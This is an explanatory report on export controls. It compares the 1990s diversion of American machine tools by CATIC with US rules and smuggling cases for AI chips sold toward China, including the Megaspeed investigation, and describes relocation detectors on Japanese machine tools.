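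Investigators in Los Angeles then proposed cutting CATIC off from all American exports. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks weapons proliferation, published their memo in *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds*. The memo describes "intentional and willful violations". Headquarters declined the proposal, saying that such an order is meant to prevent an imminent violation and that the evidence fell short of the legal standard. The investigators had also written that the press was operational, but according to GAO, inspectors in February 1996 found it connected to neither electrical nor hydraulic power.

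That month the Commerce Department approved moving the machines to the Shanghai factory that assembled the Trunkliner, where McDonnell Douglas had 14 employees. Five of the six Nanchang machines had gone there about a week earlier. The last pieces of the press arrived on 5 August 1996, more than 16 months after the company discovered the diversion. The factory already had two presses and did not plan to use a third.

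GAO concluded that the machines left Nanchang before anyone could misuse them. Commerce officials took this as evidence that the conditions had worked, but it also helped that machine tools take a long time to install. A large press needs a foundation, a building and a power supply, and six months after the last shipment Nanchang had not finished installing any of the machines. If CATIC had been able to use them on arrival, the first inspection would have come too late to prevent misuse.

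Prosecutors eventually brought a 16-count indictment against McDonnell Douglas, CATIC, several affiliates and three individuals, according to FreightWaves' *DOJ Indicts McDonnell Douglas, CATIC for Illegal Exports to China*. Boeing, which had since bought McDonnell Douglas, denied the charges. In 2001 TAL Industries, a CATIC affiliate in California, pleaded no contest to one felony and paid about $2.3 million in criminal and civil penalties, and McDonnell Douglas settled a civil case for about $2.1 million. An appeals court held that the conspiracy charge against the American manager of the China programme missed the five-year limit, because the alleged conspiracy had achieved its aim when the Commerce Department issued the licences, five years and five weeks before the indictment. Slow investigations had also caused prosecutors in Japan and Norway to miss time limits for some charges.

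### Conditions on H200 sales to China

In its chip rule of January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved some checks to before the goods leave the United States. A laboratory tests a sample of its choosing from each shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, be free of Chinese control, and have no stake in the buyer or the seller beyond its fee. It measures the chip's computing power, memory bandwidth, link speed and built-in memory, and certifies that the figures in the licence application are accurate. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and an exporter that used that laboratory loses access to the easier licence review until it finds another.

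A laboratory test might not have caught Toshiba Machine's mills, because engineers converted them only after delivery. A chip would be harder for buyers to convert, because manufacturers usually disable circuits permanently at the factory.

After delivery, the American government depends much more on what the buyer reports. The exporter must describe the buyer's building security and how the buyer screens its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or have a parent company there. Military users and other prohibited parties may not use the chips remotely, and this ban also covers algorithms trained on the chips. The buyer needs BIS's permission to pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named on the licence.

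CATIC's licences similarly barred it from exporting to Libya, Cuba or North Korea any controlled parts made on the machines. A customs officer could have found such a part in a shipment, but a file of weights can leave a data centre without passing through customs.

BIS said it would routinely check that exporters' certifications were accurate, using any method it thought appropriate. Unlike CATIC's licences, the rule does not require the exporter to make quarterly visits, though officials can add conditions to individual licences. BIS expected the rule to add about 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year. That is 17 minutes per application, which can hardly include the time needed to collect the evidence. The conditions have had little practical testing because the published approvals were still marked as unshipped.

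### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

CATIC's licences tied the machines to a place, while the chip rules also depend on who owns the buyer. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that the requirement also covers those companies' subsidiaries in other countries. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a company in Malaysia with a Chinese parent, but might not need one to supply a Malaysian-owned company there.

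In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had set licence requirements for chips going almost anywhere in the world. Exporters became unsure whether the older requirement for Chinese subsidiaries still applied, and some companies concluded that it had lapsed too. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia might have obtained high-end processors in this way, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200.

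In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that the licence requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and remained in force, so exporters should have been applying for licences all along. But the bureau allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the regulations to continue using, storing and servicing chips that were already abroad until further notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance does not define a bona fide operator.

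The confusion had lasted a year, which is a long time in the life of an AI chip. In the CATIC case, the government recovered control of the machines because it knew where they were and had refused to license their use there. A subsidiary that bought chips without a licence had made no promises to the US government about where the chips would stay or who would use them, so officials had none to enforce.

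### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The May guidance did not cover a Chinese company that rented chips from a foreign data centre. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips, also provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in the region.

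The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule regulates the chip and does not count the network service itself as an export. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies or others from embargoed countries. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, so an exporter cannot escape the rule by not asking questions.

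Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. An H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is equivalent to about 758 of these chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, whose TPP is about the same as the H200's. On 758 such chips, that would take about five months if the work divided perfectly among them. It took about two months on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. A Chinese company that stayed below the threshold could therefore still train a model like V3, which dates from 2024, but would need much longer. Today's leading models need far more computing power, so the limit is a greater obstacle to a company trying to match them.

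Operators cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing customers among several buildings, because BIS counts data centres as one system if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on this way of counting, which suggests that its practical effect is still uncertain. The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show a customer.

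The rule also covers changes made after the original sale. If an operator imports chips for local customers and later rents a significant volume of computing power to Chinese customers, it needs a licence for the new use, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that already serve such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". In the CATIC case the exporter, McDonnell Douglas, had to apply for the amended licences, whereas the November rule requires foreign operators to apply, many of which may have had little contact with BIS before.

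If the exporter reports the shipments, American-owned companies are exempt from the rule's separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries with a high risk of diversion. If a government tolerates evasion, BIS can respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements, so it can put pressure on host governments as well as companies.

The three sets of rules now treat a Chinese company differently depending on how it seeks computing power.

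| How the company gets the chips | How officials review the application |
|---|---|
| Buys H200-class chips for use in China | Case by case, if the exporter meets the January conditions |
| Buys the same chips for a subsidiary outside China | Presumption of denial, under the January rule |
| Rents more than 12,000,000 TPP from a foreign data centre | Case by case, under the November rule |
| Rents less than that from a foreign data centre | No licence under the remote-access control, though the chips may need one to enter the country |

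Oddly, the company may have a better chance of getting a licence for chips in Shanghai than for the same chips in a subsidiary's data centre in Malaysia, where American officials might find them easier to inspect. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre arrangements are contestable. BIS is accepting comments until January 2027, so it may still change the details.

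### What an inspector can see

An inspector who gets into a factory can learn a good deal about where a machine tool is. The embassy official who visited Shanghai in April 1996 could not inspect all of the more than 100 crates there, but confirmed that they held parts of every machine except the press. The size of the new building in Nanchang made the factory's intentions clear. Finding out what a machine makes is much harder, because an inspector who comes by appointment sees only the part that the factory has chosen to cut that day.

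The main difficulty with end-use checks has often been gaining entry. In 2004 China and the United States agreed on terms for these visits, which Chinese officials would arrange. Many checks still took place late or not at all, so in October 2022 BIS set deadlines. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can place the company on its Unverified List, which makes exporting to it more difficult. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. Companies on that list can receive few or no American goods without a licence. China soon allowed some of the delayed checks, and in December 2022 BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List.

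Inspectors can also check whether chips are where they should be by examining a random sample. Suppose a buyer has a licence for 10,000 chips and has secretly resold 100 of them. If an inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random, the chance that all 300 chips are present is about 0.99 to the power of 300, or 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector needs a full list of serial numbers from the manufacturer and has to read the numbers from the chips themselves, since a buyer could move labels.

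Inspecting a sample of chips does not show who is using them. A rack of processors looks the same whether it is training a model for a Chinese military laboratory or recommending products to shoppers, and the user may be in another country. Like the hour meters on CATIC's machines, a record of how hard each chip has worked does not show who used it or for what. To learn who rented the chips, an inspector needs contracts, payment records and access logs, most of which the operator keeps, and then has to trace the customer's owners, sometimes through several countries. This is closer to a bank examiner's work than to a factory inspection, and BIS now expects data-centre operators to do much of it themselves.

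Chip inspectors also have much less time than machine tool inspectors. McDonnell Douglas's first inventory came four months after shipments began, and the machines were still in crates or far from ready to run. DeepSeek needed about two months to train V3, so an operator that rented out its chips the day after a quarterly inspection could let a customer train a whole model before the next inspection.

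## Resale through third countries

Inspectors can check only the buyers that officials know about. Many restricted buyers never appear on a licence application, because an intermediary in a country with easier access orders the goods for them.

### How machines reach buyers who cannot order them

The buyer is often a front company, set up to hide the real customer. It names itself as the end user, buys the machine and resells it. Officials can take years to trace such a company, and in many trading centres a new one can be registered in a few days, so the owners can abandon a company that attracts attention and open another. They usually choose a transit state that trades with both sides and has weak re-export laws or few officers to enforce them. After two or three sales, the maker may truthfully say that it never dealt with the final user.

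Sellers can also describe a controlled machine as one that falls just outside the threshold. Toshiba Machine lied about the number of axes. Accuracy is easier to misstate, because nobody can see it by looking at the machine. Japanese police accused Horkos, a toolmaker in Hiroshima Prefecture, of declaring machining centres as a lower grade that needed no licence and shipping them to South Korea in 2004. Lewis (2008), a nonproliferation specialist, reports in *Japnese Bust Export Violator* that the buyer was an ordinary company with no part in weapons work, though police thought it might have resold the machines. The BBC mentioned North Korea and the Middle East as possible destinations, which Lewis considered speculation. The raid came four years after the shipment.

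Second-hand dealers are another source of controlled machines. A machine tool may have several owners, and the first buyer's promises to a licensing office are easily forgotten when a factory closes and its contents are auctioned. Many older machines also lack the sensors that would disable them if they were moved.

Toolmakers from Germany, Japan and South Korea also have factories in China, and a machine shipped from one of them often needs no licence from the toolmaker's home government. A buyer can also import only the controller, which is the hardest part to replace and small enough to send by courier, and fit it to a frame built elsewhere.

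The network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, used some of its machines in a third country instead of sending them to the customer. It had a Malaysian company, SCOPE, make thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya. SCOPE said it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Lewis recalls that Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer in the network, bought an American-brand machining centre for the factory. Mitutoyo, a Japanese maker of measuring instruments, sold SCOPE two machines for checking finished parts after understating the machines' accuracy, and international inspectors later found one of them in Libya. The network was exposed partly because it still had to ship the parts, and in October 2003 American and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying them from Dubai to Libya.

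### Russia from 2014 to 2022

Russia has used most of these methods on a much larger scale. After it annexed Crimea in 2014, the European Union and the United States barred dual-use exports to Russian military users. Civilian companies could still buy such goods, and the EU exempted contracts signed before August 2014.

Military and civilian buyers were hard to tell apart in Russian industry. The Kovrov Electromechanical Plant, which had worked with the Japanese toolmaker Takisawa since 2013, belongs to a state group whose companies make Iskander ballistic missiles, anti-tank weapons and air-defence guns. The United States sanctioned one of the group's main companies in 2014. In 2019, the plant announced that it would build licensed copies of Takisawa's TMX-4000, a five-axis mill accurate to 5 µm, according to *Cold War Sans CoCom*, a post on a blog about the Russian military. The plant and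 Takisawa planned to make six by the end of 2021. The plant said the mills would help it expand civilian production, but also that other factories in Rostec, the state conglomerate that controls much of the arms industry, were already interested.

The German-Japanese toolmaker DMG Mori opened a factory in Ulyanovsk in 2015, and the Russian state took control of it in 2024. Lawful business before 2022 left Russia with modern Western and Japanese machines, which the much stricter controls introduced that year could not remove.

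### Russian imports since 2022

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan and their partners stopped nearly all exports of advanced machine tools to Russia, whoever the buyer was. Chinese makers replaced many of the lost suppliers. The Financial Times, using Russian customs declarations, reported in January 2024 that monthly shipments of Chinese computer-controlled machine tools to Russia had risen from $6.5 million in February 2022 to $68 million in July 2023. Chinese manufacturers' share of Russia's imports of these tools, by value, had risen from 12 per cent before the invasion to 57 per cent.

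If the percentages and the dollar figures cover the same trade, Russia's total imports of these machines roughly doubled, from about $54 million a month to $119 million. Single months can mislead, since one large order moves the total, but these figures do not suggest a shortage. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said in 2024 that China supplied about 70 per cent of Russia's machine-tool imports. The US was arming Ukraine at the time and pressing China to stop the trade.

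Controllers are harder to count because customs statistics group them with ordinary electrical control panels. A rise in that category could come from lift controls as easily as from equipment for missile plants.

The controls raised prices. A 2025 study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the prices of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while the prices of similar goods it sold elsewhere rose by 9 per cent. Relative to other customers, Russia was therefore paying about 70 per cent more than in 2021 (1.87 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 1.72). For ball bearings, the value of Chinese exports to Russia rose by 76 per cent while the quantity fell by 13 per cent, so the average price doubled. These figures cover many kinds of dual-use goods, and the premium on a five-axis mill may differ. Delay is harder to measure, because customs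 records show when a machine arrived but not when the factory first tried to buy it.

Trade also moved to other countries. The Insider, an investigative outlet run by Russian journalists in exile, identified more than 6,000 foreign companies whose equipment reaches sanctioned Russian firms through China, Turkey, India and the United Arab Emirates, about 4,000 of them registered in China. The EU closed one such route for European sellers by banning sales of computer-controlled machine tools to Kyrgyzstan, but a dealer can register in another country. The EU cannot ban such sales to China without harming some of its own largest exporters.

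### Foreign parts in Chinese machines

Much of what the public knows about individual machines in Russian arms factories comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war and wants tighter controls. On 26 October 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published data on 30 foreign machines and instruments that it said were in use at plants making ballistic missiles and their components. According to BlackSeaNews' *ГУР* (the directorate's Ukrainian initials), the equipment came from China, Germany, Taiwan, the United States, Turkey, Switzerland and Italy. The directorate said the number of Chinese machines was growing, including five-axis ones. It listed one of these, Hyper Machine Tool's GX-650 machining centre, at the Votkinsk plant, which makes Iskander missiles and the missile section of the air-launched Kinzhal.

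The directorate also said that the Chinese machines contained European, Japanese and Taiwanese parts, such as controllers, precision spindles, bearings and measuring systems. The agency chose which 30 items to publish, so the list cannot show how common such machines are. But it names models and factories, so manufacturers with sales records can check the claims.

*Russia's War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can't Solve*, from Ukraine's state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, examined material from four years of Metalloobrabotka, Moscow's largest metalworking exhibition. In 2026 Ningbo Blin Machinery, a Chinese company under EU sanctions since 2024, displayed a machine there with the name of Japan's Fanuc on its control panel. UNITED24 Media could not establish when Fanuc had made the controller or how the Chinese company got it. Fanuc has said it takes steps to keep its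 products out of Russia.

At the same exhibition, a Russian company offered machines from South Korea's DN Solutions, which had announced in 2022 that it was suspending deliveries. Investigators had previously found DN Solutions five-axis machines at a site linked to the production of Lancet attack drones. The offer at the exhibition does not prove that the machines left South Korea after the suspension, since they could have been old stock or second-hand.

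Better evidence of how a sale works comes from the German weekly Die Zeit, which obtained internal documents from the toolmaker Priminer. The Insider's *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions* (2026) summarises its findings. Priminer has a German company in Neumünster but builds its machines in China, many of them with Siemens controllers. A list of more than 100 customers of its Russian office between 2021 and 2024 includes three arms suppliers that were already under American and EU sanctions when their machines arrived:

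| Recipient | Business | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| ENICS, in Kazan | Drones | Two machines, June 2023 |
| Kurganpribor | Components for grenades, rockets and guided missiles | September 2023 |
| A company in the Almaz-Antey group | Air defence | One machine with a Siemens controller, December 2023 |

In February 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian business Priminer Russland. Two months later, an employee of its Russian dealer wrote to colleagues that deliveries would continue under the name "Evolution". Under that label, 17 V17L machines went to Burevestnik, a sanctioned maker of artillery guns, as the Evo-7. Priminer Russland changed its name in November 2025 but kept its tax number, which made it easy to recognise. The sanctions list identified the company by name, which took little effort to change.

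Lawyers for the German company told Die Zeit that it had broken no sanctions or export laws and had no legal connection to Priminer Russland. Siemens confirmed that it supplies the German and Chinese businesses. It had contractual guarantees against resale to Russia and end-user declarations from its Chinese partner, but acknowledged that goods reaching Russia without its knowledge "cannot always be ruled out". It has opened an internal review.

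Siemens relied on the same kind of promise that CATIC had broken in the 1990s. It was less able to check whether the promise was kept, because it sells controllers to toolmakers, which build them into products for customers that Siemens never meets. Ukrainian intelligence therefore wants governments to restrict sales of controllers and other parts to Chinese toolmakers that supply Russian arms plants. It also wants inspectors to visit the declared installation address, and wants tighter checks on spare parts, software updates and servicing. These measures could put pressure on Chinese toolmakers as long as they still want foreign controllers.

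### How many chips reach China

Estimates of chip smuggling are rougher than those of Russian machine-tool imports, because the chips do not appear in Chinese customs data under their real description. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. By this estimate the trade is substantial, but the range is too wide to tell whether it is large enough to change what China's AI companies can do.

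The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Chinese buyers had received at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the previous three months. A rack with eight B200 chips cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan (up to about $489,000), around 50 per cent more than the usual price in the United States. At the higher price, $1 billion would pay for about 16,000 chips. The price had fallen from above 4 million yuan in May, so supply was apparently improving. Like Russian arms factories, Chinese AI companies could still buy restricted equipment at a premium.

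Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, citing Bloomberg, describes invoices in Chinese tax records from Sharetronic Data Technology, which sells and rents AI servers. The invoices show that Sharetronic sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, about $300,000 each. If each server held eight chips, as the Super Micro model does, the sale included about 2,500 chips. The price may not reflect the market because the companies are related, and it is unclear where the servers came from or exactly which chips they contain.

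### American prosecutions

By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into alleged chip smuggling worth billions of dollars (Department of Justice, 2026). Like the machine-tool cases, these involve front companies, false descriptions and transit through South-East Asia.

Only a few cases have led to guilty pleas. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling offences involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips that they had exported or tried to export. Prosecutors in the same investigation alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious brand, "Sandkyan", and falsely described the chips in shipping papers.

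In November 2025 the authorities arrested four people in a separate case (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). Prosecutors alleged that the group bought Nvidia chips through a Florida company that had "Realtor" in its name but did no property business. According to the indictment, 400 older A100 chips went to China through Malaysia, and law enforcement stopped two later shipments that included H100 and H200 chips.

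The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged one of its co-founders and two others, but not Super Micro itself, with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and prosecutors alleged that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. They also alleged that the conspirators set up thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse for inspectors to find. Inspectors who only counted servers would have missed the substitution. Tom's Hardware describes a similar technique, in which smugglers removed the chips from the servers after inspection.

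Singapore, a transit state, charged three men with fraud in early 2025, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about the destination of Dell and Super Micro servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Fortune (2025) reported that K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said the servers might contain Nvidia chips but that Singapore did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Prosecutors could try to prove the fraud without finding the servers.

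### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. By November 2025 it had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg analysis of customs data reported by Thairath Online. More than half were from the Blackwell generation. Its clients included the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Such rentals were generally lawful before the November rule, so having Chinese clients was not evidence of smuggling.

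American officials suspected that some of the chips Megaspeed imported had gone to China. Tom's Hardware reported that they had noticed the company importing more chips than its known data centres seemed able to hold. Citing the New York Times, it also reported that Megaspeed had bought up to $2 billion of equipment through Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and agents from BIS and Singaporean law enforcement inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singaporean officials asked the United States for help in September 2025 but said they received "limited information or assistance", according to Public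 Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which cites the Washington Post.

The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to news reports. Alibaba says it never diverted restricted chips. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that "commerce has the pen".

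In early December, AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reported that Reuters had reviewed internal records showing $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware (the headline gives the total in Singapore dollars). The records included $3.6 billion in deposits from an Alibaba unit and an $804 million order from a supplier linked to Inspur, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*. Prosecutors also subpoenaed Nvidia but are treating it as a witness, not a target, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*.

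Much of the public argument mixes official findings with suspicion, so it helps to separate them.

| Claim | Who makes it, and on what basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed poses a "significant risk" of diversion | A US government committee, in the Entity List rule | An official finding about risk, which does not say that diversion took place |
| Megaspeed signed $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted hardware | Reuters, from internal records | Reported from documents, which record contracts and not where the chips are |
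| Megaspeed sent chips to China | Unnamed officials, partly from the mismatch with data-centre capacity | Unproven, with no public charges against the company |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | US intelligence agencies, according to press reports | Unproven, and Singapore released her after finding no basis to prosecute |
| Megaspeed has links to Chinese state investment | Time, from corporate records | Reported for past investment, which would not be illegal in itself |

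The wording of the Entity List rule comes from Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), and the account of the corporate records comes from Ganguly's *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke its laws (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

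Megaspeed says that it obeys export controls and cooperated with American inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census that matched serial numbers to sales records would be better evidence on the main question than any of the contracts. But the company is paying for it, so prosecutors will probably want to do their own count. Members of Congress are also asking what Nvidia knew. Jensen Huang spent 11 hours answering questions from two House committees on 1 December, and Brian Mast, the Republican chair of one, accused him of "very willful blindness", according to Barmann (2026), in *Nvidia Subpoenaed By DOJ As Part of China Investigation*. Huang told the committees that he did not believe he had shared sensitive information with Alice Huang.

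### Machine tools and chips as contraband

Chips are much easier to smuggle than machine tools. Each of Toshiba Machine's propeller mills cost about $4.4 million and weighed around 110 tonnes, or about $40 a kilogram (roughly $140 in today's money). An H100 on a plug-in card weighs 1.2 kilograms and costs around $25,000 to $30,000, or more than $20,000 a kilogram. A complete server costs about $2,300 a kilogram because its frame, fans and power supplies add weight. If the 140,000 chips in the median estimate for 2024 had all been bare H100 cards, they would have weighed about 168 tonnes, less than two of the propeller mills.

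| | Five-axis machine tool | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Several tonnes, and over 100 for the largest | About a kilogram as a card, about 130 in an eight-chip server |
| Value per kilogram | Tens of dollars to a few hundred | Over $20,000 as a card, about $2,300 in a server |
| Servicing | Installation, calibration, spare parts and software | Little for the chip, more for the servers and network |
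| Number sold | Thousands a year | Millions a year |
| Traceability | A recognisable model in a fixed place | Identical units with serial numbers, easily moved |

A smuggler can fly a load of chips to its destination, while most machine tools have to go by sea, rail or lorry, with a crane at each end. Sellers of machine tools to Russia also have to supply spare parts and updates for years, which gives governments repeated opportunities to interrupt the trade. A chip by itself may need neither, but the Entity List may still give the American government such opportunities with Megaspeed, because the company's American suppliers now need licences even for spare parts and updates to the equipment it already has.

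A machine tool is easier to find than a chip. Ukrainian intelligence can identify the make and model of a machine at Votkinsk, and the manufacturer may be able to look up who bought it. A diverted chip is identical to millions of others and sits in a data centre that outsiders cannot see into.

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so a diversion large enough to matter leaves traces in bank records, customs data and electricity use. The kinds of chips that Megaspeed imported draw roughly 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts each, including their share of the server's other power use. Running all 136,000 would take about 180 to 245 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city uses. Investigators can compare that figure with the power supply at the company's sites before inspecting any servers.

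## Devices that lock a machine when it is moved

In the 2000s several Japanese toolmakers tried to make resale pointless by building in a relocation detector, a sensor that disables a machine tool when somebody moves it. To restart the machine, the owner had to get a code from the maker, who could then ask where it was and whether it was allowed to be there. Investigators, by contrast, usually trace a resold machine after it has reached its new owner.

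### How a relocation detector works

In the patent application *Displacement detector and machine having displacement detector*, Mizukado, Hasegawa and colleagues (2007) at Yamazaki Mazak, a large Japanese toolmaker, describe a detector that measures whether a machine has turned. A machine on its way to another factory is bound to face a different direction at some point in the journey, while one that is cutting metal stays facing the same way. They criticise an older design that locked the machine when a sensor picked up vibration, because machine tools also vibrate when they cut and during earthquakes.

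The sensor is a gyroscope attached to the machine. When someone disconnects the power, a relay closes and a rechargeable battery starts a small processor. The processor sets the angle to zero, adds each small turn that the gyroscope measures, and keeps the largest and smallest totals so far. It decides that the machine has moved if:

largest angle − smallest angle > preset limit

Suppose the limit is 30 degrees, and a lorry carrying the machine turns 90 degrees right and later 90 degrees left. The running total of the machine's rotation goes from 0 to 90 degrees and back to 0, so the largest and smallest totals differ by 90 degrees and the detector registers a move. A detector that checked only the final angle would miss the journey, because the machine ends up facing its original direction.

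The processor then records the move in permanent memory and switches itself off to save the battery. When someone reconnects the machine and turns it on, the controller reads the record, shows a warning and blocks automatic operation until someone turns a key switch or enters a password.

The gyroscope measures rotation, not position, so it cannot distinguish a move across the workshop from shipment to another continent. The maker's staff have to find out where the machine has gone by asking the owner or sending a technician. IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007) reports that the passcode on Mazak's machines changed with every move and that only the company could issue a new one. An owner could not reuse an old code or pass it on with the machine.

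### Which companies adopted it, and why

Mazak announced in December 2007 that it had begun fitting detectors to every new machine. Marubeni Citizen-Cincom, which sells lathes made by the Japanese Citizen group, had apparently done this earlier. According to Vernyi's *Machine Tools as WMDs*, it put detectors on machines for Asian countries in 2001 and made them standard on all new machines in April 2007, although IndustryWeek called Mazak's the first use of the technology to prevent export violations. Mori Seiki and Okuma, two other large Japanese makers, later adopted similar devices.

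Fitting the detector to every machine also covers second-hand sales. Under Citizen's original policy of fitting it only to exports to Asia, a lathe sold in Ohio and resold years later to a customer in Iran would have had no detector.

The makers installed the devices by choice. Vernyi's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, an editorial in the trade magazine American Machinist, described Mazak's decision as a step "beyond the letter of the law" and a personal initiative of its president, Tomohisa Yamazaki. Some owners later believed that the US government required the locks. Moody's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* relied on another website to report that this "seems" to be so. The trade press is the better source because it reported what the company said when it made the decision. The control lists also specify only which machines need a licence and do not require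 makers to install anything, although officials can attach conditions to an individual licence. Watts and colleagues recommended in 2009 that BIS encourage such features, which would have made little sense if the law already required them.

Mazak had other reasons to act in 2007. That June, the news covered the punishment of Mitutoyo, whose measuring machines had ended up in the Khan network. Vernyi reports a fine of about $350,000, a three-year ban on exporting certain products, and prison sentences for four former executives. Mitutoyo had broken the rules itself, but any toolmaker could see how damaging a link to a weapons programme would be. Vernyi also thought that a dealer might offer a factory owner 25 per cent above the price for a new machine, "no questions asked". A lock gives a dealer less reason to make such an offer, because the machine might not start.

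### How the locks fared

Brian Papke, who ran Mazak's American business, acknowledged that customers might be reluctant to buy the machines, and that some might think the detector would reduce their resale value. He said this would not change the company's decision.

The complaints that followed were mostly about lawful moves. Moody described an owner who had bought a Mori Seiki NV5000 milling machine outright and then found that it shut down whenever he moved it. Vernyi had written that moving a machine across the plant would be "no big deal", since the owner only needed a code. But a workshop with orders to fill has to wait for the maker to respond, and it depends on the maker still being in business. One machinist who commented on Moody's article had worked on machines 20 to 30 years old whose controllers came from makers that no longer existed.

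Moody also reported that makers used the locks to help repossess machines from customers who had fallen behind on lease payments, which gives makers a commercial reason to keep the device, separate from export control. Other readers pointed out that a precision machine needs levelling and checking after any move, so a lock protects the maker from warranty claims for damage that the owner caused. Makers are more likely to keep a safeguard that also helps their business than one that only loses them sales. However, these commercial benefits also give owners good reason to suspect that security is partly an excuse.

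It is much harder to establish how many machines the locks have kept out of Iran or Russia. The trade-press accounts of Mazak and Citizen give no number of refused codes. Even a complete count would miss the dealers who never bid for a locked machine, and it would not show how many of them bought another make or an older model instead. Ukrainian lists of foreign machines in Russian arms plants name models and factories, but a model's presence does not show whether the machine had a detector or had been unlocked.

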